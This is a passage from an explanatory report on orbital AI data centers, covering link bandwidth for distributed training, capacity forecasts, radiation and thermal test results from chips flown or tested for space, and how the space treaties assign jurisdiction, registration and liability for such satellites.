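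The result depends heavily on link speed. Google's proposed 10-terabit links are a hundred times faster and, by the same arithmetic, would shrink the gap to about fourfold for the cube and eighteenfold for the flat grid. Google's engineers have sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a laboratory bench. Processing more text between averages would also reduce the traffic, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point to research on training methods that communicate less. But messages would still have to pass through many satellites, and the usual averaging methods send data across the cut more than once.

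Van Berkel concludes that training leading models economically in orbit within two or three years is not credible, and that even ten years looks optimistic. The short-term judgment seems safe, but the ten-year one depends on laser links and training methods, both of which could improve a great deal in that time. A single station like Starcloud's would connect its chips with cables, so it would not need laser links between them.

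Inference needs much less coordination because each request is independent. Van Berkel expects that one satellite could hold a whole model and answer requests on its own. Its speed would depend on the chips' memory, as it does on the ground. Bargatin et al. and Gaalema et al. design for inference alone because it needs less coordination.

Some analysts instead consider training better suited to orbit than inference. Gaalema and colleagues cite an industry survey in which Vicinanza favors training in orbit, where constant sunlight suits long runs, and inference on the ground, because of delays of more than 100 milliseconds. Turyshev also regards interactive services as poor candidates and long training runs as better ones, if the data is already on board, but he focuses on a different bottleneck, the link between the satellites and the ground. For a one-megawatt satellite with one 200-gigabit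 laser, he calculates this link can carry about 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing, after allowing for clouds and for the time when no ground station is in view.

Text fits easily within that limit. In Gaalema and colleagues' design, 512 panels serve 256 users at once and produce 553 tokens per second for each. At about four bytes per token, that is four megabytes per kilowatt-hour, thousands of times less than Turyshev's ceiling. Bargatin and colleagues, who include images, audio and video, estimate about 4.5 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the ceiling. The ground link would be a problem for customers who keep moving large files back and forth, but not for a chatbot or a coding agent. A delay of a tenth of a second also matters little when a model spends many seconds reasoning before it answers.

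### How much capacity, and how soon

Forethought gives two forecasts, both assuming that AI does not transform the economy first. In the slow one, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse in mid-2030 and has built 18 Starships by 2031, each flying every six days. Their 1,095 flights that year carry the four gigawatts mentioned earlier. Forecasters expect companies to build perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centers on Earth by 2030, so orbit would hold only a small share of data center capacity for several more years.

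In the fast forecast, Starship begins deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, reaches rapid reuse in 2027 and has a fleet of at least 48 by early 2028. Each ship flies about once a day, for a total of more than 10,000 flights a year, and up to 100 gigawatts are operating in orbit by the end of 2030. The September 28 flight met the condition for 2026. The later milestones require rapid growth, and American regulators currently allow only 145 Starship launches a year. Forethought's own conclusion lies between the two. It does not expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks it could house much of the new capacity built in the decade after.

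Musk's target is 100 gigawatts a year from a million tons of satellites, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. That would take about 6,700 Starship flights a year. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, it would take 27,000, or one every 20 minutes. SpaceX was more careful in its May 2026 prospectus, writing that the timeline for reaching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Van Berkel points out that the target exceeds the capacity all companies together are likely to add on Earth in 2030, for training or for inference. Forethought expects that by the time Starship is cheap enough, chip production may be the limit, and data centers on the ground will be competing for the same chips.

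## What chips tested and flown in space have shown

The cost models assume that ordinary AI chips will work in orbit for about five years. Engineers have tested this assumption by firing particle beams at chips on the ground and by flying a few in space. The results for single chips are good, but nobody has yet flown enough computing hardware to learn how a large satellite or a fleet would perform.

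### Radiation damage and bit flips

Satellites in low orbit fly through protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field and through cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. These particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which builds up until the transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers call the accumulated exposure the total ionizing dose and measure it in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram. A single particle can also cause an instant fault by flipping a stored bit, spoiling a calculation or crashing the machine.

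Spacecraft designers often use chips built to resist radiation. According to van Berkel, Starlink satellites carry hardened versions of a microcontroller and a programmable AMD chip. But hardened chips are more expensive, slower, and several manufacturing generations older than commercial chips, so van Berkel rules them out for affordable AI computing. Orbital data centers will have to use commercial chips.

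Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published the first radiation results for a leading AI chip. They tested Google's Trillium, a tensor processing unit (TPU), and its host server at a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons was eight centimeters wide and covered the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The main heat sink blocked the top, so they aimed the beam at the underside. The protons lost some energy passing through the chassis, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board. During irradiation, the chip ran memory tests, heavy calculations and a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots.

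A chip in a sun-synchronous orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb an estimated 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years. The memory tests began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. The other tests kept running correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tried on a single chip, which would take a century to absorb in that orbit. The dose caused no permanent failures.

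Accumulated dose therefore seems unlikely to wear out a Trillium in this orbit. But the shielding weighs 27 kilograms for every square meter it covers, and SpaceX's filing includes altitudes up to 2,000 kilometers, well into the inner radiation belt, where a chip would absorb its 2 krad much sooner. Newer chips could also behave differently. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips became less sensitive to single particles as their features shrank, but that this trend ends at the 5-nanometer generation. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which SpaceX plans to fly, have still smaller features.

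Instant faults were much more common than permanent damage. The last column of this table converts Google's measurements into time in orbit, at 150 rad a year.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Average time between faults |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning, one Trillium | 17 rad | 41 days |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 107 days |
| Host server crash, memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
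| Host server crash, processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| Trillium crash | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

These rates are tolerable for inference. A chip that answered one request per second would give about one corrupted answer in three million. An operator could reduce the damage by running important requests twice.

Training is more vulnerable because the chips keep combining their results, so one chip's error can spread to every copy of the model. If 100,000 chips had the Trillium's error rate, together they would produce a silent error every 36 seconds. Uncorrectable memory errors, which halted Google's tests, would occur about every 90 seconds. At Meta's failure rate on the ground, 100,000 chips would have one failure every half hour.

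The beam may have exaggerated the memory problem. Even at its lowest setting, it delivered radiation about 7,000 times as fast as a chip would receive it in that orbit, so a second particle was more likely to hit a piece of data before the system had repaired the first error. But a proton beam doesn't reproduce the heaviest cosmic rays, which deposit far more energy in one strike. Google's engineers consider the error rate probably acceptable for inference and say the effect on training needs more study.

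Silent errors are also hard for an operator to notice. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) irradiated a much smaller device, a programmable chip running the image classifier ResNet-20. They recorded both lost availability and wrong outputs, even though the program kept running and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. All nine faults began under a wide beam that also hit the memory and other parts of the board, and none began under a narrower beam centered on the main chip. The order of the runs and the dose also differed, so the test can't identify which component was at fault. To detect such errors, an operator would need to check the outputs, for example by sending the satellite questions with known answers.

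### Starcloud-1 and other flights

Commercial computers worked in space long before the current interest in orbital data centers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NASA installed servers on the International Space Station in 2017 and 2021. In their survey *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit this work with showing that spacecraft can host general-purpose computing as well as specialized flight electronics. But the servers were inside a pressurized cabin, with the station's cooling system and a crew to look after them.

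Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite about the size of a dorm-room refrigerator, launched on a SpaceX rocket on November 2, 2025. It carried one Nvidia H100, a chip designed for data centers. The chip was about 100 times as powerful as any GPU previously operated in space, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*.

Starcloud used the H100 to train a language model on the complete works of Shakespeare with NanoGPT, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Students often use NanoGPT with Shakespeare's text as a first exercise, which takes minutes on a single GPU. The company also ran a model that Google had already trained. The Next Web calls it a version of Gemini, but Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* identifies it as Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone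 can download.

The satellite has since done some commercial work, processing radar images from Capella Space's satellites. This is a natural early use for orbital computing, because the data is already in space and the operator only has to send down the results.

A commercial AI chip can survive launch, start up in a vacuum, and both train and run models. But the training run was tiny. At its full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 would need more than 300 years to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

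An Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU on the mission also failed during launch. Li and colleagues explain that launch vibration can fatigue solder joints, and that unsupported accelerator cards, tall heat sinks and plug-in modules are poorly suited to it. Radiation tests and annual failure rates from data centers on the ground don't measure this risk.

China's Three-Body constellation, with 12 satellites in orbit, is the closest thing to a fleet of orbital data centers. It has run Qwen3 on board, which is a step beyond the image filters that earlier satellites carried but does not show that several satellites can train a model together.

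Axiom Space, an American company developing a commercial space station, has described orbital nodes for data storage, processing and AI services. In March, NVIDIA (2026) named Axiom among six companies using its chips for space missions, along with Starcloud and Kepler Communications. Li and colleagues discuss the Axiom nodes and SpaceX's plans, but regard neither as proof that very large data centers in orbit are practical.

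### Heat and power on BUPT-1

The most detailed measurements come from much weaker computers on BUPT-1, a satellite built from twelve standard ten-centimeter cubes that orbits at about 490 kilometers. Li and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Peking University equipped it with two Raspberry Pi hobbyist computers and two Atlas 200 DK boards, which are small AI accelerators from Huawei. Each board draws a few tens of watts at most. For about four months, the team recorded power, battery charge and surface temperature every few seconds.

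Heat from the boards flowed into an aluminum surface that radiated it to space and had to stay below 30°C. With one accelerator at full load, the surface reached this limit in about nine hours, and the accelerator stopped cleanly. With two accelerators, the surface reached the limit in about 40 minutes. The operating system killed the first task after about 50 minutes, and the satellite cut power to the second device after about 110 minutes.

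Doubling the number of accelerators shortened the safe period so sharply because a surface keeps warming until it radiates as much heat as it receives. With one accelerator running, the surface probably came close to that balance near 30°C, so its temperature rose slowly. With two, the balance temperature would have been far above the limit.

The battery also limited computing. In normal use, BUPT-1 drained an average of about 16% of its battery capacity. Several days of continuous computing raised this to 35%, beyond the design limit of 30%. Li and colleagues estimate that even an increase from 25% to 30% would shorten the battery's life by about a quarter. The half of SpaceX's satellites planned for 30-degree orbits would face the same problem.

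Li and colleagues saw no errors from single particles in several months of operation, but overheating ended tasks twice. They conclude that heat and energy limit computing in low orbit before radiation does. That conclusion is well supported for small boards at that altitude, and it doesn't contradict Google's results. At the rate Google measured, a Trillium would have produced only about three silent errors in four months, and the boards on BUPT-1 have much less silicon for a particle to hit.

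The shutdowns on BUPT-1 don't mean that larger satellites will overheat. BUPT-1 had no large radiator for its computers, while SpaceX is designing AI1 around one. The measurements show that a chip's rated speed can be a poor guide to how much work a satellite will do, so a regulator who counted a constellation's chips could greatly overestimate its compute.

The same group tried a more demanding workload on BUPT-1 and its sister satellite, BUPT-2. Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, heated the device from 45°C to its shutdown temperature of 55°C in 48 seconds. A request about a video could take several minutes. With ordinary software, the satellite lost its work at every shutdown and never completed a request.

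Li and colleagues wrote a program called Rover that regularly saves the model's intermediate results to storage and resumes from them after a restart. With Rover, the satellite completed most requests, including one that two power cuts had interrupted. In tests that replayed temperatures recorded in orbit, saving the results increased energy use by 3.7% to 10.4%.

Operators can also change the software after launch. BUPT-2 can contact the ground four to six times a day, for about ten minutes each time, over a link that carries tens to hundreds of kilobits per second. Sending a complete image-recognition program at 200 kilobits per second takes nearly 11 hours, spread over about two weeks of contacts. An update system called SateLight sends only the changed parts. When 10% of the code is new, the update is tens of kilobytes and takes seconds to send.

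New model weights, the numbers learned in training, are too large to send over this connection when they run to gigabytes, even if the operator sends only the changes. A satellite with a fast laser link wouldn't have this restriction, so inspecting it before launch would establish which chips it carries but not which models it will run later.

### From one kilowatt to 100

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, depending on the version, so the chip on Starcloud-1 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. The Meta cluster whose failures Forethought used in its cost model has 16,384 H100s, which together can draw about 11,500 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the equipment.

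| System | Status in December 2026 | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1, one H100 | Launched November 2025 | up to 0.7 kW |
| SpaceX AI1, 72 Rubin GPUs | Planned for late 2027 | 120 kW on average |
| Starcloud-3 | Planned, needs Starship | 200 kW |
| Meta's cluster, 16,384 H100s | On Earth | about 11,500 kW |
| One-gigawatt site | On Earth, the scale now planned | 1,000,000 kW |

AI1 would use about 170 times as much power for computing as Starcloud-1. Forethought's formula, corrected for the Earth's heat, gives about one square meter of radiator for a single H100 at radiator temperatures of 20 to 40°C. The outside of a small satellite has at least that much area. AI1 would need roughly 150 to 200 square meters of radiator, which would have to unfold after launch, and pumps to carry heat to it.

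The International Space Station sheds tens of kilowatts of heat by pumping ammonia through large radiators, which shows that the method works in orbit. But its radiators are much heavier than those planned for AI satellites, and astronauts have had to replace failed pumps on spacewalks. AI1 would carry spare pumps instead. Nobody has yet tested its lighter design with 100 kilowatts of chips running for months.

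Starcloud plans to increase the power of its satellites in stages. Its second satellite, due later in 2026, would have several GPUs, a server module from Amazon's cloud division and a large folding radiator, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation*. It would run cloud jobs for customers, including the data center company Crusoe. Starcloud-3 would weigh three tons and supply 200 kilowatts, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt. Starcloud-1 weighs at least 86 kilograms per kilowatt of chip power, though small satellites always weigh more per kilowatt because each needs its own radio, computer and steering equipment.

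Launch availability may delay these plans. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that Starcloud will have difficulty booking launches once SpaceX retires Falcon 9 in 2028. The company is also preparing a prototype for lunar orbit, which would travel on a Firefly Aerospace spacecraft in 2028, according to *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026). The mission would test Starcloud's hardware farther from Earth without making progress toward the scale of a data center.

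SpaceX plans to start with a full rack. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack it sells for data centers on the ground. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on December 1 NVIDIA unveiled the result, Kyber Galaxy, which it designed with SpaceX and might also supply for other companies' satellites. According to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026), Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs and 36 central processors into a third of their usual size. A smaller package is easier to launch, but the cooling system has to remove the same heat from less space.

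### Failure rates and training across satellites

Even if the H100 on Starcloud-1 has worked without a fault for the thirteen months since launch, that is too little data to show how often such chips fail. By a common statistical rule, if no failures occur in a given number of chip-years, the true annual rate is probably below three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Thirteen months without a fault would therefore rule out only rates above about 2.8 failures a year, and such chips could still last an average of just five months.

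Showing that the failure rate is below the 9% a year Forethought assumes would take about 33 chip-years without a failure. One AI1 satellite, with 72 chips, could provide those in less than six months. If a few chips failed, the test could still show that the rate is below 9%, but it would have to run longer.

Losses of whole satellites are harder to measure because all the chips on a satellite share its pumps, power supply and steering. The twelve Three-Body satellites, in orbit since May 2025, had accumulated about 19 satellite-years by December 2026. Even if none had failed, the loss rate could be as high as 16% a year. That would rule out the higher of the two rates Turyshev compares, 10% and 20%, but would not confirm the lower. Satellites with heavier computing loads and larger radiators could fail more often, so their operators would need to collect their own data.

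Training across satellites has been tested even less. Starcloud-1 has a single working AI chip, so its NanoGPT run didn't involve sending results between chips, let alone between spacecraft. Starcloud has ordered laser terminals from SpaceX for its next 25 satellites, which would let it try training across them. Those terminals would be much slower than the links Google's engineers consider necessary for training, and Google's bench test of faster links used stationary transmitters.

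## What the space treaties say about who has jurisdiction

Territory settles most questions about who may regulate a data center on the ground, because the state where it stands can inspect, tax or close it. A data center in orbit is outside every country's territory, so authority over it depends on who launched the satellite, who registered it and who runs it.

The relevant rules come from three United Nations treaties. The main one is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, whose full title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The 1972 Liability Convention (*Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*) covers damage. The 1975 Registration Convention (*Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*) covers the lists states keep of the objects they launch.

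### The main articles

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state can acquire any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. The United States therefore can't make an orbit American territory, however many American satellites fill it. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* argues, partly from Article II, that orbital data centers would use up a shared resource without most countries' consent. But the treaty doesn't require consent, and Article I leaves space free for every state to use. Objectors have better grounds in Article IX, which obliges states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult before an activity that could cause harmful interference. A constellation of a million satellites could plausibly trigger the duty to consult, though that wouldn't give objectors a veto.

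Article VI makes states bear "international responsibility" for national activities in space, whether public or private. It also requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". This is stricter than ordinary international law, under which a state usually answers for a private company only if the state itself failed to take due care. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) traces the rule to a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private business out of space and the United States wanted to leave room for it, so they agreed that companies could take part as long as some government took responsibility for them.

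Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage, and the Liability Convention sets the detailed rules. If a satellite falls on a house or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state has to compensate the victims whether or not anyone was careless. If it hits another satellite, the launching state pays only if it or a company it is responsible for was at fault. Where several states took part in a launch, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can then divide the cost among themselves.

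Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty provides the closest substitute for territory as a basis for jurisdiction. The state that carries a satellite on its register "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object" while it is in space. "Control" here means the legal power to give orders about the satellite, which a state can have even without the equipment to communicate with it. Von der Dunk calls this jurisdiction "quasi-territorial". It lets a government apply its law on board much as it would inside its borders. Under the same article, going into space doesn't change who owns an object, so a company's chips remain its property in orbit.

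### Why only a launching state can register a satellite

A satellite's owner has fewer choices of registry than a ship's owner, who can often choose among many countries. The Registration Convention defines the state of registry as "a launching State on whose registry a space object is carried". A state is a launching state if it launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. When several states qualify, they decide together which of them will register the satellite, and they can agree separately on who exercises jurisdiction and control.

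The restriction keeps jurisdiction with the states that would have to pay for an accident. If any country could register any satellite, jurisdiction could pass to a government that would never face a claim. Von der Dunk describes a foreign operator launching from a state's territory. The state can refuse the launch or attach conditions, but it has no direct legal control over the operator once the satellite has separated from the rocket and a ground station abroad has taken over. It remains liable for as long as the satellite exists, so von der Dunk recommends that it insist on registering the satellite itself to keep authority over it.

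The word "procures" weakens this restriction because no treaty defines it. Von der Dunk lists interpretations that include making a launch happen, paying for it, and even licensing it. Lawyers also disagree about whether a private company's purchase counts as procurement by its state. If it does, a developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with light rules, have it sign the launch contract, and ask that country to register the satellite. If only governments can procure launches, neither the subsidiary's country nor the parent company's would qualify to register the satellite unless it provided the launch site or launched the satellite itself.

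A country that has joined only the Outer Space Treaty could argue that it may register an object even if it isn't a launching state. Article VIII refers simply to the state "on whose registry" an object appears. The requirement that this be a launching state comes from the Registration Convention, which has fewer members. The launching states would have a strong reason to object, since they would remain liable.

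### One satellite and five states

Suppose a company incorporated in state A launches a satellite full of AI chips from state B. State C registers the satellite. A control center and antennas in state D send it commands, and customers in state E use the models it runs. All five states have joined all three treaties.

C's position is the weakest, because keeping a register doesn't make it a launching state. Unless C procured the launch or otherwise took part in it, the Registration Convention doesn't entitle it to register the satellite. B is certainly a launching state because it provided the launch site, and A may be one if its company's purchase of the launch counts as A's. The table is based on the assumptions that a subsidiary in C bought the launch and that this purchase is enough to make C a launching state.

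| State | What it may do | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| A, the company's home | Regulate the company wherever it operates | Probably authorize and supervise the company; pay for damage if it also procured the launch |
| B, the launch site | License or refuse the launch and attach conditions | Share liability permanently; agree with C on who registers |
| C, the registry | Exercise jurisdiction and control over the satellite | Record the satellite and inform the UN; share liability; probably supervise |
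| D, the ground stations | License, inspect or close the control center and antennas | Possibly supervise, if the operator runs the satellite from there |
| E, the users | Regulate the service offered to people in E | Nothing specific to this satellite |

The uncertain entries come from Article VI, which leaves "national activities" undefined. Von der Dunk distinguishes three schools of thought. One takes the phrase to mean the activities of a state's nationals, which would make A responsible. Another borrows the launching state from Article VII, which would make B and C responsible, and perhaps A. A third holds that a state is responsible for whatever it has the legal power to control. That would make A responsible through the company's nationality, C through the register, D through the control center on its territory, and B at least for the launch.

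The third interpretation is the most convincing because it makes little sense to hold a government responsible for something it has no power to stop. It also has some support in later documents. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which few states have joined, and a General Assembly resolution on satellite television both tie a state's responsibility to its jurisdiction. Whichever interpretation is right, at least one state is responsible for the satellite.

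Article VI gives E no special role, but E still has some power over the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, explains that states commonly claim jurisdiction over conduct in their territory and over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. E could forbid the company to sell its service to people in E, or fine a local subsidiary, but it could not order C to switch the satellite off.

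If the company ran a model that all five governments wanted to stop, A could order the company's managers to shut the model down, C could give the operator a binding order about the satellite, D could disconnect the control center, and E could ban the service. B would have the least power over a satellite already in orbit, although it could refuse to launch replacement satellites.

The largest projects are much simpler than this example. SpaceX is an American company that launches mostly from American territory and controls its satellites largely from there, so the United States would be A, B and D for nearly all of Starmind, and is the natural state of registry too. China has the same roles for the Three-Body constellation. Jurisdiction could become more complicated if a service moved work between several operators' satellites. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026), a paper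 on data centers spread over different orbits, points out that data might start in one jurisdiction, cross satellites registered in others and reach a user in yet another. It recommends that the software assigning work to satellites treat legal limits as constraints, alongside delay and energy. Each satellite would still have its own state of registry, so regulators would need a record of which satellite had processed what.

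### Testing the claim of a legal vacuum

In his JURIST essay, Sharma writes that data centers leaving the atmosphere enter "a legal vacuum". He bases this partly on Article VI, which he says keeps a satellite under the supervision of its "Launching State", but the article gives that duty to "the appropriate State Party". He is right that the United States has jurisdiction and control over a SpaceX satellite, but it has them under Article VIII, as the state of registry.

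The mistake makes no difference for SpaceX, because the United States would fill all these roles, but it matters a great deal in the five-state case. Under Sharma's version, B would have to supervise a foreign company's AI service for years because it once provided a launch pad, while A and D might have no duty. The actual wording allows the duty to fall on a state with real power over the operator. It is less certain but covers more situations.

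*When Satellites Think for Themselves* (Loring, 2026), a March 2026 article by a lawyer at the American firm Jones Walker, describes a "governance vacuum", but most of the problems it identifies come from too many claims to jurisdiction. In one example, separate companies build the satellite, write its AI, launch it and operate it, with launch, registration and headquarters in different countries. An operator in that position might not know whose privacy law to follow. That is a serious problem, but it is different from having no law to follow.

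LaRivee and Petit (2026) argue in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that no legal framework governs who owns space data or where it goes, because the treaties cover objects that states launch and "space data is not launched". The premise is largely correct, since none of the three treaties contains a rule on data. But no comparable worldwide treaty settles who owns the data in an ordinary data center either. National laws and contracts do that, and they still apply when the data is stored on a satellite. Under Article VIII, the state of registry can apply its law to the computers on board, and other states can apply theirs to the companies and customers involved.

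LaRivee and Petit also ask whether the sovereign wealth funds that bought SpaceX shares might own the data. The space treaties give investors' governments no rights over a satellite. Von der Dunk mentions the distribution of shareholders as one possible test of a company's nationality, so a very large foreign stake could have some bearing. But a minority holding in a company incorporated and headquartered in the United States is unlikely to change anything.

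Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026), two lawyers at the Portuguese firm Abreu Advogados, reply most directly to the claim that orbital data centers operate in a regulatory vacuum. They write in *In orbit* that the centers operate in a physical vacuum "but not in a regulatory vacuum". They treat the law of the state of registry as the first layer, then add the rules that apply to the operator and its customers. They also expect overlapping or competing claims to jurisdiction when a constellation's supply chain spans several countries. Their account fits the treaties much better than Sharma's or Loring's.

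Sharma is still right that no space treaty obliges the United States to enforce Indian or European privacy law on an American satellite. But the same is true of a server in Virginia, so putting the server in orbit doesn't create the problem.

### Whether flying over a country gives it jurisdiction

The space treaties don't support the idea that a country's laws apply to a satellite passing over it, or that the country owns the data the satellite processes. An aircraft needs permission to enter a country's airspace because states have sovereignty over the air above them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out sovereignty in outer space, and Article I makes space free for use by all states. Loring imagines an American satellite processing Europeans' data while "China and Russia assert their laws apply during transit", but doesn't identify any Chinese or Russian law that applies to satellites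 passing overhead. LaRivee and Petit also wonder whether the states a satellite flies over might own the data it processes.

States have never agreed on where airspace ends. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025), one delegation at a May 2025 meeting wanted a treaty to put the boundary no higher than 110 kilometers. Others thought the law should depend on what a vehicle does, not on its altitude, and saw no need for a boundary. The disagreement matters for suborbital flights and high-altitude balloons, but not for orbital data centers, which operators plan to fly at 500 kilometers or more.

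In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, a group of equatorial states claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in that orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, circles at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stays over one point on the equator. *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (2026) explains that the claim did not become the governing rule. States instead coordinate positions and frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, without acquiring title to them. One delegation at the 2025 meeting still spoke of states' "sovereign rights" over the geostationary orbit.

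If a country can't claim jurisdiction over a satellite that stays above it, it has an even weaker claim over one that passes in seconds. A satellite at 650 kilometers, the altitude in Google's design, would cross Luxembourg from south to north in about 12 seconds. It would cover about 400 kilometers of ground in the minute a model might spend reasoning about one question. Such a satellite misses many countries on each orbit because it follows a single line around the planet, which turns about 24 degrees before the next orbit. Loring writes that these satellites pass over every jurisdiction every 90 to 120 minutes, but that is only the time one orbit takes.

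A country gains power when a satellite's operator uses something on its territory. It can license an antenna that receives the satellite's signals, and regulate a company that sells the results to its residents. That power doesn't depend on the satellite's route. If a customer in Kenya gets an answer from a satellite over the Pacific, relayed by other satellites, Kenya has the same authority over the sale as it would if the answer had come from a satellite overhead.

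### Where the worry is right

The treaties give several governments power over an orbital data center without guaranteeing that any of them will use it well. The wording of Article VI is part of the problem. It draws on a 1963 General Assembly resolution that gave the duty of supervision to "the State concerned", which fairly clearly meant a state responsible for the activity. The Outer Space Treaty changed this to "the appropriate State", in the singular, but gave no test for choosing among several candidates. In the five-state case, A could point to C's register, C to D's control center, and D to the company's home in A. Von der Dunk finds that states with national licensing laws have treated themselves as the appropriate state, which makes overlapping supervision more likely than a gap. But we can infer little from this about states without such laws.

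Article VI also sets no minimum for supervision, so a state doesn't have to inspect anything, demand reports or be able to switch a satellite off. It must ensure that national activities conform to the treaty, which has no rule about how anyone trains or uses an AI model. Article III requires states to follow the rest of international law, including the United Nations Charter, which might matter if an orbital AI took part in an attack on another country. For ordinary AI safety, a government could reasonably argue that it had done its duty if it authorized a satellite and tracked its orbit but never asked what models it runs.

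Registration reveals little about an orbital data center. A state has to give the United Nations the satellite's designator, the date and place of its launch, the launching states, its basic orbit and its "general function". For that last item, "computing" might be enough, even for a satellite with 72 of the most advanced AI chips. The state doesn't have to name the operator, count the chips or identify the customers, and updates about a working satellite are optional. Since operators can load new software after launch, even a detailed first entry could soon be out of date.

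The Liability Convention is no substitute for supervision. It defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point out that it was written for physical damage, whereas a data center is more likely to cause a data breach, an interruption of service or a loss of stored data. If a model running in orbit helped an attacker wreck a power station, lawyers could argue about whether the satellite had "caused" the damage. The convention doesn't cover harm to the launching state's own nationals. Governments that can't settle a claim can take it to a commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

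A sale in orbit can separate legal authority from practical control. Suppose an American company sells a working satellite to a company in a country that had no part in the launch. According to von der Dunk, the buyer's country becomes responsible for how the buyer uses the satellite, but it isn't liable for damage and can't register the satellite, because it was never a launching state. The United States keeps legal jurisdiction while a foreign control center sends the commands. The Registration Convention mentions agreements about jurisdiction among launching states, which would not include the buyer's country, so the two governments would have to make a separate arrangement. An operator that replaces its satellites every five years may not need a sale in orbit. If private purchases count as procurement, it could have a foreign subsidiary buy each new launch and change the constellation's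 registry one satellite at a time.

Launches from the high seas could leave a larger gap. According to von der Dunk, the rule on launch territory ensured that at least one state would be liable even for an entirely private launch. That guarantee failed when the Sea Launch consortium began launching rockets from international waters. On the narrowest interpretation, in which only governments can launch, procure or provide a facility, a private launch at sea would have no launching state. No state could then register the satellite under the convention or gain jurisdiction through a register. The company's home state could still regulate the company as its national, but there would be no second layer of control through registration.

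Some states are outside the treaties. The Secure World Foundation's *Growth of Committee membership and universalisation of the five United Nations treaties* (2025) counts 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty in early 2025. Another 21 states had signed but not ratified it, including Iran, which launches its own satellites. The Liability Convention had 100 parties and the Registration Convention about 76. Some states join one treaty but not another. Malaysia, one of the 21, joined the Registration Convention that September, according to The Star's *Malaysia formalises participation in international space treaty REG 1975* (2025). Any party to the Outer Space Treaty can leave on one year's notice.

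This gap is narrower than it looks from the numbers. Many lawyers regard the treaty's basic principles as customary law, which binds states that never joined. A company in a country outside the treaties also still needs a rocket, and nearly every country that can put a satellite in orbit is a party. The launch state would be liable for the satellite and could insist on registering it. A government with its own rockets and no treaty obligations would be much harder to constrain.

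### What governments actually do

The treaties bind states, so a company that ignores them answers only to the national laws that a government has passed and chosen to enforce. The treaty texts are good evidence that someone has authority over an orbital data center, but poor evidence of whether anyone exercises it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* makes the same distinction for data centers on land, where a government can claim jurisdiction without gaining control over the infrastructure or its data.

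Space law gives governments few ways to check what another country's satellite is doing. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's stations and equipment, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it provides no right to inspect a satellite in Earth orbit. Article XI asks states to report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which lets each state decide how much to report. In 2025 a United Nations working group was developing a standard form for these reports, but states would not be required to use it.

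New treaty rules are unlikely to come soon. At the Legal Subcommittee's May 2025 meeting, some delegations felt that private activity had grown enough for them to remind each other of the duty to supervise it. A year later, the United States told the subcommittee that the existing framework was effective and "further legally binding agreements" were unnecessary, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Even if other states negotiated an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty, it would bind only those that accepted it.

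The meaning of "continuing supervision" depends mostly on national practice. One government might review every model before an operator uploads it, while another might issue a one-page licence and check only for collision risk. Both could claim to comply with Article VI, and its wording alone would not prove either wrong.

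## What regulators have decided so far

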